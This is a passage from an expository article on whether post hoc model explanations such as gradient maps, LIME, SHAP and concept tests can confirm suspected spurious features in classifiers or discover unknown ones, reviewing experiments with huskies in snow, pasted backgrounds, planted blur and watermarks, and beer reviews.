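# Confirming Suspected Spurious Features and Discovering Unknown Ones with Model Explanations

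## Spurious features, model explanations, and two ways to look for a fault

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, and ordinary training lets it use anything in those examples that predicts the label. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who takes over a neural network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. A hospital is about to start using the network, and she does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. Model explanations are procedures that indicate which parts of an input, which concepts or which training examples contributed to a prediction. Could they help her discover that the network relies on the tag?

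The tag is a *spurious feature*, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Papers also call this a "spurious signal", "artifact" or "shortcut". Test images from the same source carry the same tags, so she can't tell from a high test score whether the model relies on them.

A model relies on the tag if its output changes because of the tag. The tag can be in the data without correlating with the label, and it can correlate with the label without the model relying on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious correlation as a property of the data, which becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a cancer centre that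 stamps the time on its X-rays. The timestamp predicts cancer because the centre sees more cancer than a general hospital does, but a model could still ignore it and use only the medical evidence.

A model may not rely on a feature even when the feature correlates strongly with a label, and the clearest evidence of this comes from text. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, meaning that the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high where the word occurs as where it does not. This correlation is a property of the dataset, so a model's reliance on the word has to be tested separately. Of ten such features, the language model BERT relied on nine and its relative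 RoBERTa on six. The test did not show that either model relied on one feature with an odds ratio of 10.01 ("always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second). Reliance can also vary between models with the same architecture. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, found that image models of the same design differ substantially in their reliance on spurious features when they are trained differently.

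Calling a feature spurious also requires knowledge of the task, which no statistic supplies. The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind a bird is spurious if the task is to judge the bird by its body, but relevant if the task is to sort birds by habitat, in which case the plumage is spurious. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the research literature and found four grounds on which authors object to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it does social or ethical harm. They apply all four to a real pneumonia model that had learned to detect a metal token which technicians place on the patient during a chest X-ray. All four grounds apply to the token, as they do to a hospital tag, but they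 may not all apply to the lake behind a waterbird. So even a perfect explanation could only show the engineer that the model uses a feature, and she would still have to recognise that it should not.

### Three kinds of explanation

*Feature attribution* scores each part of an input by its importance to the output, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap. The simplest version is the gradient map. Write $F(x)$ for the score that the model gives to one class on image $x$. The map assigns to each pixel $x_i$ the value

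$$\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

which is how much a tiny change in that pixel would move the score. Such maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the speckle may come from gradients that fluctuate sharply between images no human could tell apart. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image many times over, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps.

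A deeper problem is that the gradient can be zero even when the output depends on the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a single-input network whose output equals $x$ from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no attribution, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients along the straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's change from the baseline. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the line and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. The attributions always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

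*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no gradients. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels (or a text into words), switches off random subsets of them, records the model's output each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express that, because sepia is a *distributed feature*, spread over the whole image and not tied to any object.

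SHAP uses an idea from game theory, treating features as players who share a payout. It switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, measures how much the output changes at each switch, and averages each feature's contribution over the possible orders. This can give a different answer from Integrated Gradients on the same function. For example, if a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), Integrated Gradients credits the whole change to the first number, which sets the minimum, while SHAP's averaging credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one method over the other is somewhat subjective.

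The user supplies an input and a class to explain for each of these maps. Integrated Gradients and SHAP also need a baseline, and LIME needs a way to divide the input into parts. The user doesn't have to name a feature in advance, so attribution seems suited to finding unexpected ones. But each map covers only one input, and a map of an X-ray without a tag can't highlight a tag.

The *concept test*, known as TCAV, asks about a whole class at once. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, have the user collect example images of a concept, such as stripes, along with a set of random images. The procedure then runs as follows:

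1. Feed both sets through the network and record the activity in one of its inner layers.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v$, stands for the concept.
3. For each image of the class in question, compute the slope of the class score in that direction, $\nabla h \cdot v$, where $h$ is the class score as a function of the layer's activity.
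4. Report the share of images for which the slope is positive.

If nudging the activity towards "tag" raises the arthritis score for 150 of 200 arthritis X-rays, the result is 0.75. Any collection of images will yield some direction, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5. In some of their experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough to define a concept. However, the user has to think of the concept first, and someone who tests only bone shape and joint spacing gets no score for the tag.

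*Training-point ranking* lists the training examples with most influence on a given prediction. The question behind it is how much the model's error on a test input $x_t$ would change if training had given a little more weight to example $x_i$. A standard approximation, the influence function, answers without retraining:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i).$$

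Here $\ell$ is the loss (the measure of error), $\nabla_\theta$ its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The estimate can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues computed it on a simpler linear model that they had trained to imitate the original. The user needs the training data and a test input. If the engineer chooses a tagged X-ray, she may notice that the top-ranked training images also have tags, but if she chooses an untagged one, she may have no reason to notice tags.

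### Confirmation and discovery

An explanation can serve two purposes, depending on what the user knows at the start. In *confirmation*, she has a named feature, inputs that contain it and the class it points to, and she tests whether the model relies on it. In *discovery*, she doesn't know the feature and has to find and name it. Adebayo and colleagues list what each method requires for confirmation, and the requirements are similar. Attribution requires inputs with the suspected feature and a map for the class associated with it. The concept test requires the concept and the same class, and training-point ranking requires a test input that contains the feature. The engineer has none of this, and an auditor who receives a finished model usually doesn't either.

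Discovery does sometimes succeed. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the predictions of a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from those about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and the explanation of a single post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. It helped that the feature was a word, since LIME works in words, and that anyone can see "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. It also helped that the word was common. A reader who looks at explanations for five randomly chosen posts has about a 71% chance of seeing a word that occurs in 22% of them ($1 - 0.78^5$). For a feature that occurs in 1% of inputs, the chance is about 5%, and the reader must still notice it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which reviews newer techniques, still counts the detection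 of spurious correlations as a significant challenge.

Many real situations fall between the two. A user may know that a model has a fault, because it fails at a second hospital, but not what the fault is. She may have a list of possible features and need to pick out the right one. In a user study by Adebayo and colleagues, half of the participants were told of potential spurious features, while the other half, the blinded participants, were not. Or she may have a rule about where legitimate evidence lies. Kang's method removes small patches of an image one at a time, measures the effect on the model, and treats important patches outside the box around the object as a sign of spurious features. This would catch a tag in the corner of a photograph but miss one on the object itself.

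A language model can also write the list of candidate features. Ravuru and Srivastava had one read unlabelled training examples and propose surface patterns, each written as a short rule that a computer can run on any text. They kept the patterns that correlated with a label in two separate portions of the data, then tested whether the classifier relied on them. This is discovery from the user's point of view because no person named a feature in advance, though each final test is a confirmation. The search can find only features that such a rule can express, which the researchers say excludes topic and style.

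### Testing a named feature without an explanation

If the engineer does suspect the tag, she can test it without explanations. She takes 200 X-rays that have no tag and that the model does not label as arthritis, pastes the tag into each, and runs the model again. If 176 predictions switch to arthritis, the tag alone changes the model's prediction in 88% of cases. If a second model's predictions switch on 9 of the same images, or 4.5%, that model makes little use of the tag.

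Adebayo and colleagues call this fraction the spurious score and use it to sort their models. A *flawed model* scores above 0.85 for one of the features, which shows that it relies on a spurious feature. A *clean model* scores below 0.1 for every feature tested and every class, though it may still rely on a feature that nobody tested. Models in between fall into neither group.

The engineer could also run the test in reverse, by taking 100 tagged X-rays that the model labels as arthritis and painting over the tags. If 30 predictions switch, the tag was decisive for those 30. The other 70 don't show that the model ignores the tag, since those knees may show real arthritis, and either the arthritis or the tag alone may have been enough to produce the label.

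Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, ran both versions on a real dataset of skin photographs. Coloured calibration patches appeared in 46% of the images of benign lesions and in none of the malignant ones. When they painted the patches out of benign images, 21.1% of the predictions changed to malignant. Removing patches alone would have greatly understated the danger, because pasting them into malignant images cut the share of cancers that the classifier caught from 0.886 to 0.191.

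As a control, Nauta and colleagues trained a second classifier on images without patches, so it could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions. Inserting patches still cut its detection rate from 0.839 to 0.512. Filling the same areas with artificial skin produced no such drop, so the patches were not simply hiding something important. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacted to an object that was absent from its training images. In any such test, some predictions may therefore change because the edit looks unfamiliar, and a comparison model that could not have learned the correlation helps to estimate how many. Editing text raises a similar problem, since removing a word can change what a sentence means. In a check of 100 rewritten sentence pairs that Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure had accepted, 94 still had the correct label.

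All of this requires a feature that someone can name and can cut out or paste in. Zhou and colleagues point out that for almost any dataset, nobody can realistically anticipate every artifact, which they say is why people turn to attribution maps. When a user can name and edit the feature, the add-or-remove test measures reliance more directly than a heatmap does, so she most needs an explanation when she is looking for features she doesn't already suspect.

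### Why experiments plant features

To test whether explanations can confirm suspected spurious features or discover unknown ones, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, and natural data do not provide them. If a heatmap highlights the corner of an X-ray, the model may be using the corner or the explanation method may be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that reliably distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged their maps by whether the highlights fell on the object. A map would score poorly on that criterion if it correctly showed that a flawed model was relying on something other than the object.

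Researchers plant spurious features in training data so that they know which model is flawed and why. They paste a tag into every training image of one class, train a model on the altered data, and train a clean model for comparison. A good explanation of the flawed model should point to the tag, and anyone who judges the clean model to be flawed has raised a *false alarm*.

A model does not necessarily rely on a feature planted in its training data. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds with planted backgrounds and found that a model trained on it could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone, or both together. A heatmap that did not highlight the background might therefore have been correct. Adebayo and colleagues used the add-or-remove test to check whether each model relied on the tag, stripes or blur they had planted in X-rays and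 dog photographs. Zhou and colleagues instead scrambled the labels before planting anything. If a coin toss decides each image's label, the original content predicts nothing, so a model that scores well above 50% on a large test set must be using the planted feature.

Researchers who plant a spurious feature know what to look for, and this matters when interpreting their results. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which coughs corrupted the training data of a model that recognises emotions in speech. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average score of 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the paper concludes that they would expose the problem to a developer unaware of it. But the recordings studied contained coughs, and the people scoring the explanations knew to look for them. In the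 example shown, the explanation of the model trained on the original data also gave the cough some weight, so an unsuspecting developer would have had to distinguish a strong highlight from a weaker one and decide which was cause for concern.

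## A visible background: huskies in snow and birds against sky

In two early studies, from 2016 and 2020, researchers planted a spurious feature that anyone can see, the background of a photograph. If explanations can expose any spurious feature, they should expose this one.

### Huskies in snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to the output of an early layer of Inception, a Google network already trained on other images. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or something light at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

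The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten test photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students then answered whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Next they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which show the patches that counted most towards each prediction, and answered the same questions again. Nothing in the published procedure suggests that anyone mentioned snow to them.

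The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of the 27 before the explanations to 3 afterwards, while the number who named snow as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

The students discovered the feature in the sense that they named it without anyone pointing it out. But the photographs gave a strong hint even without explanations. Snow matched the prediction in all ten pictures, while the species matched it in only eight, so a student who compared the two errors with the other pictures could work out the rule. Without those errors, every wolf would have stood in snow, no husky would have, and the classifier would have looked perfect, which is the situation facing the engineer with the tagged knee X-rays.

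People can learn a lot about a model from its predictions alone. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked participants which of five attributes of abstract cartoon animals mattered to a model. Participants who saw only a grid of images sorted by the model's output were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 84.5% for those who saw counterfactuals, which are generated images showing what would change the output. The difference was not statistically significant. A third group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the model and scored 32.2%, well below chance. The questions named each attribute, so this task was easier than finding the snow.

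At least 13 of the husky students mentioned snow only after seeing the explanations, but it is hard to say how many needed them. The students answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, and some may have noticed the snow because they looked again. No comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations. The experiment also didn't include a classifier that didn't rely on snow, so it couldn't measure how often students would wrongly distrust a sound model. Some might have done so if the model's explanations had included a patch of background.

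In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) later added some of the missing controls. They used a similar set of husky and wolf photographs to bias a network, and assigned each of 242 online workers to a single condition. Participants studied five photographs with the network's predictions, then guessed its output on seven new photographs without any explanation, and did this three times. The network was wrong on half of the examples, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky did not help.

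In the last round, people who had seen no explanations guessed the output correctly 62.9% of the time. A sham heatmap, which marked whatever stood out in the photograph and ignored the network, gave 61.4%. Three attribution methods did significantly better than no explanation over the whole experiment. Their last-round scores were:

- 84.1% for Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from the responses of the network's internal filters;
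- 78.1% for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes;
- 78.0% for SmoothGrad.

So some heatmaps help people learn a rule about snow, and the sham condition makes it unlikely that they help only by holding people's attention. But these participants saw an even larger share of errors that hinted at the rule than the husky students did, and they had to predict outputs, which people can do without naming the feature.

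The benefit also disappeared when Colin and colleagues used a harder task with kit foxes and red foxes, which their network often confused. None of the six attribution methods they tested helped. They attribute this to heatmaps showing where to look but not what matters there. Snow and grass look so different that the location is enough, but if a heatmap highlights the ears of two similar foxes, the viewer still doesn't know what about the ears matters.

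The husky experiment has since become a stock example, and some later accounts get its details wrong. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes all ten predictions as incorrect, which would have made the task quite different. The instructions for a user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describe a model that learned to use snow by mistake, because most training images of wolves happened to include it. In the 2016 experiment the researchers chose the snow, so the experiment does not show explanations uncovering an accidental fault. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations* also fairly objects that this was a simple two-class problem with an obvious bias, and that the result may not carry over to more complex problems.

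### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tried many more attribution methods on a much larger dataset. They cut the animals out of about 10,000 photographs of birds and dogs, then pasted every bird onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They trained a small network on these images to tell birds from dogs. To check that it had learned the backgrounds, they gave it pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, and it assigned the matching label 97% of the time.

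They reasoned that a correct heatmap for this network should highlight the background, so they compared the heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with two masks, each representing an ideal heatmap. Both masks give the animal zero weight. The stricter mask gives full weight to the whole background, while the looser one weights the background by the same method's heatmap for the background without the animal. For example, if a method highlights only a few bamboo stems when there is no dog, the looser mask gives weight only to those stems.

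The comparison used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 paper gave a rule of thumb that 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. The methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the looser mask. Thirteen of them scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the stricter mask, and the other two scored 0.063 and 0.075.

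VarGrad had the highest score on the looser mask, 0.98, but scored 0.075 on the stricter one. It makes the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but takes the variance of their maps instead of the average. The looser mask is built partly from the method's own output, so the score partly compares that output with itself. A method that produces nearly black maps with a few bright specks could score very well on this measure, since two nearly black maps look alike, and very badly against an evenly filled background.

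In another experiment in the same paper, Adebayo and colleagues computed VarGrad maps for pictures of clothing with two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.92. High similarity can therefore come from the method or the picture, regardless of what the network has learned. The scores of 0.78 to 0.98 support the paper's conclusion that the heatmaps gave weight to the planted background, but they are a poor measure of how accurately the heatmaps did so.

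Adebayo and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that they knew the spurious feature ahead of time, so this part of the study tested confirmation.

### Did the network ignore the animals?

Both masks are appropriate only if a correct heatmap leaves the animal dark. The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background is enough to determine the output, but not that the network ignores the animal. Zhou and colleagues found that, on this dataset, a model can also be accurate from the animal alone. An accurate heatmap of such a model might highlight both, which would lower its score under the stricter mask. A score of 0.6 could therefore come from a poor heatmap of a network that uses only the background, or a good heatmap of a network that uses both.

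Zhou and colleagues raise two subtler problems:

- **The outline of the animal.** A bamboo forest with a dog-shaped hole in it still contains the shape of a dog. If a heatmap highlights everything around the dog, the network may be using the dog's contour, which is legitimate evidence.
- **Missing features.** A network can use the absence of something as a cue. A highlight on the dog's body might mean that the network found no sky there, in which case the heatmap is reporting a background cue at a place where the mask allows none.

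However, none of this shows that the bird and dog network was sound. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained one network on pictures where waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds always on land, and another on pictures where the background was unrelated to the bird. They then tested both networks on birds against plain grey and on all combinations of bird and background. The figures are each network's accuracy on the group of images it handled worst.

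| Training backgrounds | Bird on grey | Bird on land or water |
|---|---|---|
| Always matched the bird | 94% | 38.4% |
| Unrelated to the bird | 94.7% | 91.9% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on the bird alone. But the first fails badly when bird and background conflict, so it relies on the background even though it can recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a class score on this kind of data is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If the 2020 network worked the same way, it did rely on sky and bamboo, and the correct heatmap would have divided the credit between animal and background. Adebayo and colleagues could have tested this directly by putting birds on bamboo and dogs on sky, but they report no such test.

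The results still show that the background alone could determine the network's output, and they give weaker evidence that the heatmaps reflected this. The similarity scores don't measure how correct each heatmap was, because nobody established what the correct heatmap would look like.

### Fifty-four people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked whether people could use such heatmaps to recognise a flawed model. They trained another, larger network to distinguish ten dog breeds, each shown against its own background, such as beagles in a canyon, pugs on a highway and Great Pyrenees in snow. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them reported some experience with machine learning.

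The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four breeds at a time, each with the model's prediction and a heatmap. They rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason, either from a list of four or in their own words. Besides the flawed model and a clean one, they judged models with other faults, such as one trained on randomly assigned labels.

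| Heatmap | Clean model, median (mean) | Flawed model, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people clearly preferred the clean model. With Integrated Gradients, the medians were equal, and the flawed model's mean was slightly higher. Even where the median was 2, some participants recommended the flawed model. The model trained on random labels got medians of 1, 2 and 1.

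For all three kinds of heatmap, a majority said that the flawed model's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. One likely reason they didn't reject the model outright is that its predictions looked fine. Participants judged the other faulty models mainly by their wrong labels, but the researchers tested the flawed model on dogs against the same backgrounds as in training, where its labels would mostly have been right. The students in the husky study could use two wrong labels to work out how the model was using the highlighted snow. A participant in this study saw a correctly labelled beagle and a highlighted canyon, and had to decide whether the model was bad, the heatmap was bad, or the canyon was harmless. She could not tell from four breeds on four backgrounds that every beagle in the training data had stood in a canyon.

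The question may also have made the ratings more lenient. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 3 might therefore come from someone who missed the problem or from someone who saw it and still thought the model was good enough to sell. Participants did not have to name the feature, so we can't tell from the ratings how many had discovered it. The pictures may also have helped them find it, since Sixt and colleagues say the pasted backgrounds in a similar dataset look artificial and make people suspect that the background matters.

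Zhou and colleagues' objection also applies to this study, although the study did not depend on masks. The paper reports the test on empty backgrounds only for the bird and dog network. The dog-breed network may have learned to recognise the breeds as well as the backgrounds. Without a test on swapped backgrounds, it is hard to say how badly the network would have failed a customer, or how wrong a participant was to recommend it.

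## Blur, brightness and hue in bird photographs

The bird and dog network might have used the animals as well as the backgrounds, so Zhou and colleagues made the animals in their own photographs useless for predicting the label. They also planted blur, dimming and colour shifts, which alter how part of a photograph looks without adding an object and are harder to point to than a bamboo forest.

### Coin-toss labels

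The photographs came from Flickr, 1,200 for each bird species, and the researchers paired species that a network easily confuses, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. For each pair they changed the data in two steps before training a network:

1. They reassigned the labels. Each photograph kept its label with probability $r$ and otherwise got the other one.
2. They applied a manipulation, such as blur, to every photograph whose new label was positive, and left the rest alone.

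When $r = 0.5$, about 1,000 of the 2,000 training photographs of the two terns get the positive label, and roughly half of those show each species. A network that recognised the species perfectly would therefore be right only half the time. But if the researchers blur the positive photographs, the blur predicts the label perfectly, so a network that scores well above 50% must be using it. On 200 test photographs, a network that ignored the blur would have about a 0.3% chance of scoring 60% or more by luck, and about a 1 in $10^{44}$ chance of scoring 95% or more.

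For other values of $r$, a network without access to the manipulation has an expected score of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.8$, for example, only a score above 80% proves that a network uses the blur.

A correct map should put its weight on the *effective region*, which Zhou and colleagues define as the set of pixels that a manipulation changes. If the two classes get different manipulations, the region includes the pixels that either one changes, because a network can also use the absence of a feature. For example, if positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the network may classify a photograph as negative because the top edge has no watermark. A map that highlights the top edge is then correct.

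The *attribution percentage* is the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the region $R$, where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$:

$$\text{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{\text{all } i} |s_i|}$$

If the absolute scores add up to 1,000 and 690 of that lies inside the region, Attr% is 69%. When $r = 0.5$ and the network is nearly perfect, a correct map should score close to 100% whatever the size of the region. A map of random noise would score about 40% on a region that covers 40% of the image, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the region's size.

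| Manipulation | Change to the photograph | Effective region |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Softens everything outside a circle | The surroundings |
| Brightness | Dims the middle, most strongly at the centre | A central disc |
| Hue | Shifts the colours up and down along a vertical stripe | The stripe |
| Pixel noise | Gives random pixels in a vertical stripe random colours | The stripe |
| Watermark | Prints "IMG" and four random digits somewhere in a rectangle | The whole rectangle |

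### How much attribution fell in the right place

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and a random manipulation. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, the researchers computed five kinds of map: gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

No method came consistently near 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. The average pixel inside the region got about three times as much attribution as the average pixel outside it, which is much better than noise. But nearly a third of the attribution fell on pixels that could not have contributed to the network's accuracy. SHAP's score also depended strongly on the manipulation, which someone looking for an unknown feature doesn't know.

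The researchers then looked at networks partway through training. As accuracy rises, a network must be relying more on the manipulation, so Attr% should rise too. It rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. In the other cases, the trend was slight or noisy.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar test to a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker plants in training data to force a chosen label. The study measured how much of the pattern fell within the top 10% of a map's pixels as the network learned it. In one example, this coverage correlated with the network's response to the pattern at 0.979 for the gradient map and 0.607 for LIME. So some maps do follow growing reliance on a local pattern. However, the correlation doesn't measure how much of the pattern a map covers. Coverage that rose from 2% to 4% could correlate just as well as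 coverage that rose from 2% to 90%.

Zhou and colleagues also made each manipulation more or less visible without changing its region, for example by printing the watermark in type from 7 to 15 pixels high. SHAP's score rose with the type size, although the size shouldn't affect the map if the network relies on the watermark either way. SHAP was therefore weakest on the small watermarks that a person is most likely to miss unaided. The other methods showed no consistent trend, and none reliably exposed the faint manipulations.

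In these tests the labels had nothing to do with the birds, unlike in any real dataset. Zhou and colleagues therefore also raised $r$, which made the original picture partly predictive of the label. No single division of credit is then correct, but the averaging rule behind SHAP gives a range. If $r = 0.7$ and the network is perfect, the manipulation raises accuracy by 0.5 when added first (from 0.5 to 1) and by at least 0.3 when added after the original picture (from at most 0.7 to 1), an average of at least 0.4. The original picture adds at most 0.2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, an average of at most 0.1. The manipulation should therefore get at least 80% of the credit. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as they should, and the gradient map stayed within the correct range on photographs that had the watermark. Neither pattern held for the other manipulations,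 even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate this rule.

### A missing watermark

In the watermark runs, the maps often gave the rectangle more weight when it contained a watermark than when it was empty, even though the network's accuracy on both classes depended on that region. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network learns to detect the watermark and predicts "negative" when it finds none. If so, a map has no object to highlight when the prediction is negative. LIME has the further problem that it works by hiding patches of an image, so it can hide a watermark and record the change in the output, but it can't add a watermark to an image that has none.

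The absence of a feature is easier to show when the feature has a fixed position. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on images of cats and cars, with a small white square in the top-left corner of every car image. On test images with the square, the peak fell on it 96% of the time for a saliency map and 100% of the time for a Grad-CAM map. On images without the square, the peak fell in the same place 56% and 92% of the time. So Grad-CAM usually pointed to the top-left corner even when the square was missing. A user who didn't know about the square would still have to guess what the network was checking for there.

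Even when an attribution method highlights a visible watermark, this is weak evidence that the network relies on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. The watermark predicted the label only in the first set, and only networks trained on that set did much worse when the correlation disappeared. Yet all five attribution methods tested gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever set the network was trained on. On photographs without the watermark, they gave the same area about average importance, even though a missing watermark in the first set predicted "cat" as strongly as a watermark predicted "dog".

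The presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, while which of the two sets the network was trained on explained 2% or 3%. Processing an uninformative watermark may be useful to a network, for instance to discount it where it covers the animal, so some attribution there isn't necessarily an error. But a user who sees the watermark highlighted can't infer that the network uses it as evidence for "dog". Clark and colleagues tested one standard type of network with the methods' default settings, and other combinations may do better.

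### What a perfect map would leave out

Suppose every map were free of these errors and put exactly the right weight on every pixel. Suppose also that the tern photographs had a different planted feature, with the hue of the whole bird shifted slightly towards red whenever the label is positive and the background left unchanged. With $r = 0.5$, an accurate network must be using the hue. The effective region is the bird, so the perfect map highlights only the bird, and its Attr% is 100%.

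For a healthy network that separates real terns by the shape and markings of the whole bird, a perfect map also highlights the bird. An engineer who compares the two maps has no reason to prefer either network, and she may well approve the flawed one because its map avoids the background.

A heatmap has only one number per pixel, so it can't show which property of the pixel the network uses. The same pixel is highlighted whether the network uses its hue, its brightness, the sharpness or blur of the patch around it, or its position on the outline of a wing. For the gradient maps in this study, the researchers started with three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, but added up their absolute values to draw the map.

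Colin and colleagues suspected the same limit when heatmaps failed to help people with images of foxes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it directly in *TextCAM*, using computer-generated red or blue cubes and balls. They trained two classifiers on top of the same network, one for shape and one for colour. In the examples they show, the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps of the same object are nearly identical.

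In a second experiment, they trained a shape classifier on objects whose colour matched their shape 90% of the time. They then switched off the 175 of its 2,048 internal channels that carried the most information about colour. Accuracy on a test set with balanced colours rose from 75.7% to 84.3%, so the classifier now relied less on colour. The Grad-CAM maps stayed much the same.

Zhou and colleagues' manipulations were an easier test for heatmaps than the red terns would be. They had to be limited to part of the photograph, because if a hue shift covers all of it, the effective region is the whole image and every map scores 100%, including random noise. No bird is shaped like the hue stripe, so a user who saw a vertical band highlighted would probably ask why. With the other distributed features, even a perfect map could mislead her. For dimming, the map highlights the centre, which looks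 like attention to the bird. For blur, it highlights the surroundings, which suggests that the network uses the habitat, and she might spend a week swapping backgrounds to test this. The blur that Adebayo and colleagues added to X-rays raises the same difficulty.

An attribution map that highlights the right object can be a poor sign that a model no longer relies on a spurious cue. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a coloured patch, a matching background or a colour cast over the whole image as a spurious cue. They trained some networks with a penalty that pushed the attribution onto the clothing. This raised the share of attribution there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on images of the clothing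 alone raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, though it was less effective against the colour cast. Cutting out the background removes a patch in the corner but leaves the cast on the clothing.

### Articles in beer reviews

Explanations can fail even when their format suits the feature, as an experiment with text shows. Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews and randomly labeled each one positive or negative. They then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Anyone can read words, so an explanation that highlighted the articles would have shown a user where to look and what was there.

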